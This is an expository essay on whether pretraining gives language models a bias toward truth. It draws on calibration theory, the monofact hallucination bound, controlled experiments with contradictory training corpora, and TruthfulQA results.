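Suppose a model always gives the right date for people in its training text, who account for 80% of the questions. The text always states a date and never says "I don't know". The model could treat the other 20% of questions in several ways:

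| Response to questions about unseen people | Wrong dates | δ |
|---|---|---|
| spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 20% | 0 |
| always says "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 |
| always says 1 January | 20% | 0.20 |

If the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates for an unknown birthday, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold. Only the known birthdays then count, so the model's total and the text's total are both 80%. If the model instead always answers "I don't know" for unknown birthdays, that answer has a probability of 100%, which is above the threshold, although it never appears in the text. The model's total rises to 100%, while the text's stays at 80%.

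A model that always answers 1 January is just as miscalibrated and no more truthful. A high δ makes it possible for a model to avoid falsehoods but doesn't guarantee that it will.

A benchmark's ECE can be very different from δ. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its top answer on half the questions and is right on 60% of them. On the other half, it assigns 60% and is right on 90%. If all its other answers are below the threshold, both totals are 75% and δ is zero, but the ECE is 0.30.

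ECE also compares a model with an answer key, while δ compares it with text. If the text contains errors, a model that repeats them as often as the text does can have a δ of zero and still look overconfident on a benchmark. A low ECE on MMLU therefore does not show that the theorem's δ is small for birthdays, though minimizing log loss could plausibly produce both. Kalai and Vempala caution that GPT-4's multiple-choice chart shows a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

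### Testing the link between rare facts and falsehoods

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any record that did not match a real film counted as false.

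The share of false records rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%, as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%. This rise agrees with the theorem, but a calibrated model should have produced nearly 100% falsehoods at the highest monofact rate. If the theorem's assumptions hold for these records, the model's miscalibration at that rate must have been above 0.4. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. They also found that the exact slope varied with the type of model, so the 50% figure does not generalize.

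Next, the researchers kept the monofact rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models. They counted 312 of the 5,000 training records twice, about 6% of the data, which worsened calibration and in some cases halved the share of falsehoods. The models gave the repeated records more probability than their true frequency justified, leaving less for false combinations. Repeating every record restored the original relative frequencies, and both calibration and the share of falsehoods returned to their starting values.

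The method also worked in some neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained language model, on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut falsehoods by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to the base models in the benchmark studies, repetition late in training increased falsehoods, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8–10%. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how the two architectures use context.

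The effect of miscalibration on falsehoods also depends on the kind of miscalibration. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used the same bigram set-up to study differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Like repetition, this training made the models miscalibrated, but it increased falsehoods because it makes true records harder to learn. Repetition moves probability towards those records.

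### One correct solution and one wrong one

The theorem assumes that all the training text is true. But real training text often contradicts itself, which raises the question of whether a model favours the true answer when a false one is equally common.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contained the same mistake.

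For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, which could not be predicted from the problem. A consistent false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in the brackets, would give 2x + 5 here and a predictable wrong answer to every similar problem.

The usual test of a model's preference compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. When errors can take many forms, this test overstates how strongly a frequency-matching model prefers the correct answer. Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers and the model cannot predict which one the corpus uses. It gives 50% to the correct answer and divides the other 50% among the wrong ones, about 4% each. The correct answer is then twelve times as probable as each wrong one, although the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability.

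Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A frequency-matching model has a share of exactly 50%, whether it has memorized the particular error or spreads its probability over all of them. These are the results by model size:

| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer wins the pair | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | One consistent rule: share |
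|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0%, nine points above what frequency matching would give. The pairwise win rate was 37 points above chance, about four times that margin. With a second corpus containing different problems and errors, the share was 59.4% at the same model size.

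The smallest models' low shares against random errors probably arose mainly because these models had not learned the arithmetic well. The shares below 50% do not show that the smaller models were biased toward wrong answers. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus without any errors. The largest gave 99.7% of the measured probability to the correct answer, but the smallest gave it only 64.1% because it had learned the arithmetic poorly.

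The correct answer had no advantage over the consistent false rule at any size. Its share was slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

### How much the 59% shows

The correct answer can have a 59% share without having more than half of the model's total probability, because the measure leaves out text that the error generator could never produce. If a model gave 50% to the correct answer, 35% to the possible errors and 15% to other strings, the share would be 59%. Krestnikov acknowledges that the error-free models do not rule out a bias of this kind in models trained on contradictions.

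A test with more errors makes stray probability less likely to be the full explanation. With one, two and four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching predicts that correct solutions get shares of 50%, 33% and 20%. The models gave them 56%, 45% and 36%. Stray probability alone could explain these figures only if the fraction of the errors' probability that went to impossible strings rose from roughly a quarter to roughly half as the number of errors increased.

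The same test shows that frequency still matters a great deal, since the correct answer lost its majority once there were two errors for each correct solution. Frequency also dominated when the errors followed one consistent rule. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Each problem had only one false answer, so the flaw in pairwise comparison does not affect these figures.

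When the errors in a model's training text are scattered across different wrong answers, the model's output can be more accurate than that text, even if the model has no preference for the truth. Suppose a frequency-matching model gives 40% to the correct answer and 10% to each of six wrong ones. If it always chooses the most probable answer, it is right every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the correct answer's probability to 73%. *Transcendence* (2024) found this effect in chess models trained on games by many imperfect players, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it "skill denoising". The effect depends on sources making different errors, because a mistake that most of them share would be amplified in the same way.

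### Errors with a pattern that a model can learn

The random errors and the consistent rule differ in both how predictable they are and how many wrong answers are possible. Krestnikov separated these two factors in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem kept the same set of about 17 or 18 possible errors, and only the method of choosing which one appeared in the corpus changed.

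In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the size of the error, so a model could learn to predict it. In others, the error depended on the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. These are the correct answer's shares on new problems:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
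| by three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – |
| by two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – |
| by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| no wrong answers in the corpus | 97.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The correct answer's share was about 55% when the errors were random and about 43% or 44% when one digit determined them. Models with 1.12 and 2.16 billion parameters gave similar results. Predictable errors therefore removed the correct answer's advantage, and increasing model size within this range did not restore it.

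Although the correct answer's share was below 50%, the 474-million-parameter model still gave it more probability than the one wrong answer that the false pattern selects. The correct answer had about 64% when only those two were compared. Taken together, the averages imply that the correct answer had about 43% of the measured probability, the selected wrong answer about 24%, and all the other wrong answers about 32%. A model that had fully learned the pattern would have given those other answers no probability. The correct answer's low share may therefore partly reflect a half-learned pattern or weaker arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

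### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's title comes from an earlier hypothesis that models favour the truth because it compresses better. A set of random errors takes more information to describe than one correct rule, so a learner biased toward short descriptions should favour the rule. In the current version, Krestnikov keeps this idea as motivation but no longer presents it as an established mechanism.

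The main evidence that a more complicated set of errors is harder to learn had come from corpora with several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise win rate from 47% to 79%, but only because the same probability was divided between two wrong answers. The correct answer's share against all the errors hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Another experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store between 1 and 64 numbers. As the rule became longer, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one error in the corpus, but fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%, when measured against all possible errors. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false rule's description, along with earlier claims that it appears at every model size and that consistent errors do worse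 than chance.

The shortest version of the false rule was fully consistent, yet the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Consistency alone is therefore not always enough for a false rule to do as well as the correct one. The reason may be that this rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but the paper doesn't test any explanation.

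### Conflicting facts from different sources

In Krestnikov's corpora, a solution's style does not indicate whether it is correct, but real text contains many such clues. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two contradictory life stories for each of 1,000 invented people. Five texts supported each version, and the versions differed in style.

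The model gave more probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, and to the correctly spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. Newspaper and scientific-report versions won about equally often. Each comparison had only one competing answer, so dividing probability among many errors could not have caused these results. However, a win rate does not measure how large the difference in probability was.

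Neither version was true, so the preferences reflect signs of reliability. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and had neutral texts support one group's claims more often than the other's. The model then favoured that group's claims even about people for whom there was no supporting text. Giving newspaper-style and novel-style texts equal support erased the model's preference for newspaper style, and supporting the novels nine times as often reversed it.

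The probability a model gives an answer can therefore differ from that answer's frequency in the training text, because the model also uses patterns in the rest of the text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for a small transformer trained on equations from simulated speakers, some more truthful than others. When the data contained a recognizable group of truthful speakers, the model gave the true answer a higher probability for more truthful speakers. Without such a group, the results varied widely.

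*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removed the clues from style and speaker. Each training example contained two statements, which were either both correct or both random. A model could therefore predict the second statement better by checking whether the first was correct. Small transformers first memorized the correct facts and gave them nearly full probability in every context. Much later in training, they learned to lower that probability after a false statement.

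"Correct" in this experiment means the most frequent answer for each subject. The models learned to recognize when a text departs from what the corpus usually says, which helps them predict text whether or not the usual answer is true. Ravfogel and colleagues also found some clustering of false claims in real news articles. In only 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article were both events marked as not having happened, but this was about twice the rate expected by chance.

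### From small models to large ones

The monofact theorem applies to models of any size, because more computing power can't reveal an arbitrary fact that the training text leaves out. Using the theorem to predict a real model's errors requires a monofact rate for each type of fact, and the 20% for birthdays is only an illustration. Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. For example, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns such habits can make fewer errors.

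The experiments on contradictory answers are harder to generalize. Krestnikov's advantage for correct answers over random errors appears in both main corpora only at 86 million parameters. On new problems, GPT-2-like models had shares below 50% up to 202 million parameters and only 51.2% at 413 million, while a newer design reached 56.8% at about the same size. Architecture may therefore matter as much as the number of parameters. The larger models also saw less than half their training text, and all the problems were mathematical.

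A model's preference for correct information is difficult to measure in ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently, such as by changing France to Japan throughout. The models did not favour the original text over the consistent substitution. For random replacements, even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible wrong versions. A model trained only on correct paragraphs assigned the correct version just 5.6% of the measured probability, so this share could not be used to detect a preference.

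Small models may be informative. *How do language models learn facts?* cites earlier evidence that fairly small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. But Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, found a clear difference between invented and real subjects. They continued pretraining four models on contradictory facts, and in all four, uncertainty between the competing answers emerged in the last few layers. The researchers then tried to change the models' answers by copying the activity of one attention layer from a model trained without the contradictions. At the same layer of GPT-2 XL, this changed 21% of the answers about invented people but only 9% of those about real subjects.

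The orderly progress in small models may not carry over to full pretraining either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models' ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true rose and fell between pretraining checkpoints, so a result from one stage of training may not hold at the next.

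## What calibration implies about a bias toward truth

On most benchmark questions, the true answer is also the one people usually write, so good calibration doesn't show that pretraining pulls models toward the truth. Base models' confidence roughly matches the answer keys on most benchmarks, and those keys mostly list true answers, but a model could achieve this match by learning to predict what people write.

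### The two premises

The first premise has good support for lettered options and short direct answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treat it as an established finding. But it is always a claim about a particular set of questions, and any model that makes confident mistakes is badly calibrated on some set. For example, if a model is tested only on the false statements to which it gives a probability above 50%, its confidence is always above 50% but it is never right. Test writers move toward such a set when they throw out the questions a model answers correctly.

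The second premise depends on what the people who write an answer key count as true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, sets an unusually explicit standard. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if astrologers believe it. An outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7% of them, though some of those disagreements were probably the researcher's mistakes. Keys also go out of date. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering models' outputs, describes a revised TruthfulQA that drops outdated questions and has 791 in total, down from 817. Flaws on this scale could shift a measured calibration error by a few points, but most of the key would still be true.

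### Calibrated about text or about the world

On many tests, base models' confidences vary widely and still match their accuracy, which is some evidence that the models track the truth. Calibration alone cannot show this, because a model that gives every option 25% on a four-option test is calibrated even if it has no information about the answers.

A more serious objection is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, which does not make it calibrated about the world. Commenters on dynomight's forum post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023) raised this when discussing why the base version of GPT-4 was so well calibrated. Sune would have expected good calibration if the model had continued a story many times and someone had counted how often an event happened. Even that method requires the opening to be representative and writers not to favour one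 kind of ending. Sune saw no similar reason to trust a percentage that the model writes down, since the percentages in its training text are unlikely to be calibrated. justinpombrio added that if people always rounded probabilities to the nearest 10%, base GPT-4 would do so too.

The GPT-4 chart showed the probabilities of option letters, which resolves part of the puzzle. People may be badly calibrated, but an answer sheet contains only letters, not degrees of confidence, so the model can't copy human overconfidence from it. Base models' written percentages were poorly calibrated, as the commenters' argument would suggest. The commenters' general point still applies to letters, because the letter that follows a question in the training text is the one somebody wrote.

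How much this matters depends on how often the text is wrong. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated about text. Write $a$ for its top answer, $w$ for the answer the text goes on to give, and $t$ for the true answer. Among questions with confidence $p$, the text gives the model's answer with probability $p$. The model's answer can match one of $w$ and $t$ without matching the other only when the text is wrong, so

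$$\bigl|P(t=a\mid p)-p\bigr|\;\le\;P(t\ne w\mid p).$$

If the text is wrong on 4% of the questions at every level of confidence, the model's calibration error against an answer key with no errors is at most 0.04. A model that only matches text will therefore look well calibrated on any subject where people nearly always write the truth.

Calibration would be better evidence of a truth bias if passages in the training text often contradicted each other. Suppose that on every question, 70% of passages give the true answer and 30% give the same false one. A model that matches these frequencies assigns the true answer a probability of 70%, but its top answer is always right, so it is underconfident by 30 points. A model whose truth bias raises that probability to 85% is underconfident by only 15 points, so the bias improves its calibration.

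But a simpler explanation for 70% confidence on an exam question is that the model probably has not learned the fact well, even though nearly every text that contains the question gives the same answer. Measuring calibration alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### What calibration and discrimination show together

Calibration is still informative despite the objection about text. A calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence, so a model that averages 80% confidence in its top answers to four-option questions must be right on 80% of them, far above the 25% it would get by guessing. If its confidences also vary, someone without the answer key can keep only the answers with confidence above 90% and expect at least nine in ten to be right. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) values were useful in this way, while those of the smaller Gemma model were not, despite a similar ECE.

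Calibration with strong discrimination shows that a model has usable information about which answers people accept as true. Kadavath and colleagues similarly describe their tests as checking whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

The difference between accepted and true answers would matter a great deal for a model trained only on texts from before Copernicus. Such a model could have excellent discrimination and good calibration on an astronomy exam of the time while assigning almost all its probability to the Sun going round the Earth. It would be very poorly calibrated against a modern answer key. On most of MMLU, no one has yet noticed a comparable gap between what is accepted and what is true.

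### Questions where the popular answer is wrong

TruthfulQA covers subjects on which common beliefs and the truth differ. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that have a high probability in the training text. They kept the first 437 after checking that GPT-3 did not consistently answer them correctly. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model.

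One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors being made of glass, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Another question is what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, and GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics. So a model can repeat a falsehood that few people believe, in this case because a lot of fiction mentions those laws.

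GPT-3 did best with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful. The human in this comparison could use the internet.

| | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Human |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 58% | 94% |
| True and informative | 21% | 87% |
| False and informative | 42% | 6% |

"No comment" counts as a true answer, so GPT-3 could score 58% for truthfulness while giving an answer that was both true and informative only 21% of the time.

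Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these controls, so the original wording was probably not what confused them. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These findings fit the idea that larger models learn popular errors better, along with everything else. The results date from 2021 and do not describe current models.

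A frequency-matching model should be very badly calibrated on such questions. If 60% of the relevant text gives the popular false answer, the model assigns that answer 60% probability and is always wrong, for an ECE of 0.6. Discarding questions that the model answers correctly increases the measured error further. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the test writers discard 700 of those 900, the model is right on 200 of the remaining 300. Its accuracy is now 67%, so it looks overconfident by 23 points even though the model has not changed.

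Miscalibration on TruthfulQA would therefore not surprise Nakkiran and colleagues, who exempted the test from their theory in 2025 and did not measure calibration on it. But in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest base model they tested was well calibrated on TruthfulQA.

### Why lettered options might help

Both positions can be right if the lettered format changes which text the model is predicting. The 2022 prompts differed from an ordinary question in several ways that could have made true answers more likely.

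Kadavath and colleagues showed their models the answer options, which the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA does not do. It calculates the probability of each reference answer separately, then takes the true answers' share of the total. By that measure, none of the models that Lin and colleagues tested did significantly better than guessing, and larger models again did worse. Kadavath and colleagues saw no such decline with size. They also used different models, so the format may not explain the difference, but it could plausibly have this effect. "Seven years of bad luck" has a high probability as a string of words because it is a stock phrase, an advantage it loses when the model answers with a letter such as B.

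Seeing the options may also help a model identify the correct answer. One TruthfulQA question asks which company makes the objectively best razor, and *DISCO* gives "Gillette" as a typical model's reply. The correct answer is that there is no objectively correct answer. A model that would never have written this answer might still recognize it as the kind of option that is usually right. The revised benchmark's new format has only two options, the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, and the benchmark's creators recommend this format over the original multiple-choice version. Guessing is right half the time in the new format, so its calibration figures would not be directly comparable with older ones.

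The exam layout may also matter. In the training text, the answer after a list of lettered options usually comes from teachers and test writers, who are more careful than the average person online. The true answer could therefore be the most frequent one in exams even if the popular error is more frequent everywhere else. A model that matched frequencies within each kind of text would then look truthful on exam questions without any bias toward truth. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 prefers newspaper style, which shows that a model can use such clues.

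The 2021 results suggest that hinting at carefulness in the prompt is not enough by itself to make a model give true and informative answers much more often, at least for GPT-3. Changing the prompt greatly changed how often GPT-3's answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative, so the more truthful prompts must have worked mainly by producing more non-answers. Multiple-choice tests do not usually offer a non-answer, so the same caution might appear there as lower confidence, which would improve calibration on questions the model gets wrong.

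Solved examples in the prompt may also explain the TruthfulQA result. When Kadavath and colleagues put examples in a prompt, they drew them at random from the test itself. A few solved TruthfulQA questions show the model that the popular answer is wrong and that the literally true answer is marked correct. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for prompts without such examples, and suspected that including them would overstate how truthful a model is in practice. Kadavath and colleagues do not state how many examples, if any, the prompts behind their TruthfulQA chart contained, so this explanation may not apply.

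An experiment could separate these explanations by showing a base model the same lettered options, without solved examples, and changing only the description of the source, for example from a science teacher's quiz to a collection of folk beliefs. If the model's confidence shifted to the superstitions under the second description and back to the true answers under the first, its good calibration would depend on predicting a careful author. If its confidence stayed on the true answers, the result would be harder to explain by frequency matching.

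### Surprising truths in newer base models

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* comes close to testing this without revealing whether the model should judge what is true or what sounds true. Either standard could fit the solved examples equally well, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims include 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

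The study measured accuracy, not calibration. OLMo 3's accuracy on these claims swung during pretraining, but its accuracy on ten ordinary datasets did not show the same swings. A single further training step had almost no effect on its behaviour in this group of tests, so the swings are not just step-to-step noise. It seems more likely that the model retained the facts and their influence on its answers changed than that it forgot hundreds of facts and then relearned them.

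The changes in accuracy might reflect only a shift in how often the model answers "True". If the surprising truths are all true and the misconceptions all false, as their names suggest, a model that answered "True" more often would improve on the first set and get worse on the second, without any change in how well it told truth from falsehood. Averaging accuracy over both sets at each checkpoint would largely remove this effect. If accuracy rose and fell together on both sets, that would be much better evidence that the model had changed how it uses what it has learned.

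### Three different claims about truth

"Pretraining gives models a bias toward truth" can mean at least three things. A model might contain information about what is true. It might give true answers more probability than their frequency in the training text would predict. Or it might state truths by default when asked a question. These claims need different evidence, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the others.

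Calibration and discrimination together bear on the first claim, as do probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on simple statements, then tested them on right and wrong answers to 50 questions from each MMLU subject and on the model's own answers to trivia questions. If a probe transfers to new material, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when it answers. A probe that detects truth and one that detects general acceptance would differ on common misconceptions, but most of this evidence concerns settled facts, where the two would give nearly the same results.

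Testing the second claim requires knowing how often each answer appears in the training data, and so far only controlled corpora provide those frequencies. In those experiments, models sometimes favored correct answers over scattered errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov considers the consistent rule a controlled version of what happens on TruthfulQA, and considers the benchmark's results consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. They are also consistent with a weak preference. If 80% of passages repeat a misconception and the other 20% give the true answer, a model that gives the true answer 30% of the time has a truth bias but still repeats the misconception most of the time. Failures on TruthfulQA are therefore evidence only against a truth bias strong enough to overcome popular errors.

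The third claim is about what a model writes, and good calibration can count against it. A calibrated model that gives its top answer 70% will state something else 30% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1, and nearly everything it states about arbitrary facts missing from its training text will be false. Always choosing the most probable answer keeps the model from stating less probable ones, but does not help with misconceptions. Lin and colleagues generated their answers at a temperature of zero, so GPT-3's falsehoods came from its most probable tokens, not from unlucky draws. The meaning of "by default" is also unclear for a base model, which has no fixed speaker. The same model may continue a textbook with the truth and a horoscope with nonsense, and predict both texts well.

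None of this evidence extends easily to disputed moral or political questions, because they have no agreed answers against which to measure calibration. If a model gives one side 60%, that figure may roughly reflect the share of writers who take that side rather than the probability that they are right. TruthfulQA mostly avoids this problem by using factual claims that reliable public evidence can settle.

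Questions about the future avoid this problem in another way, because no training text can state the outcome, and people can usually agree on it later. dynomight gave GPT-4 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold that were settled after the model's training data ended. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. But GPT-4 was a post-trained model, and it gave its probabilities as written numbers. One commenter asked why dynomight had not looked at the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead. Doing that with a base model would test whether its probabilities match real outcomes on questions whose answers it could not have copied.
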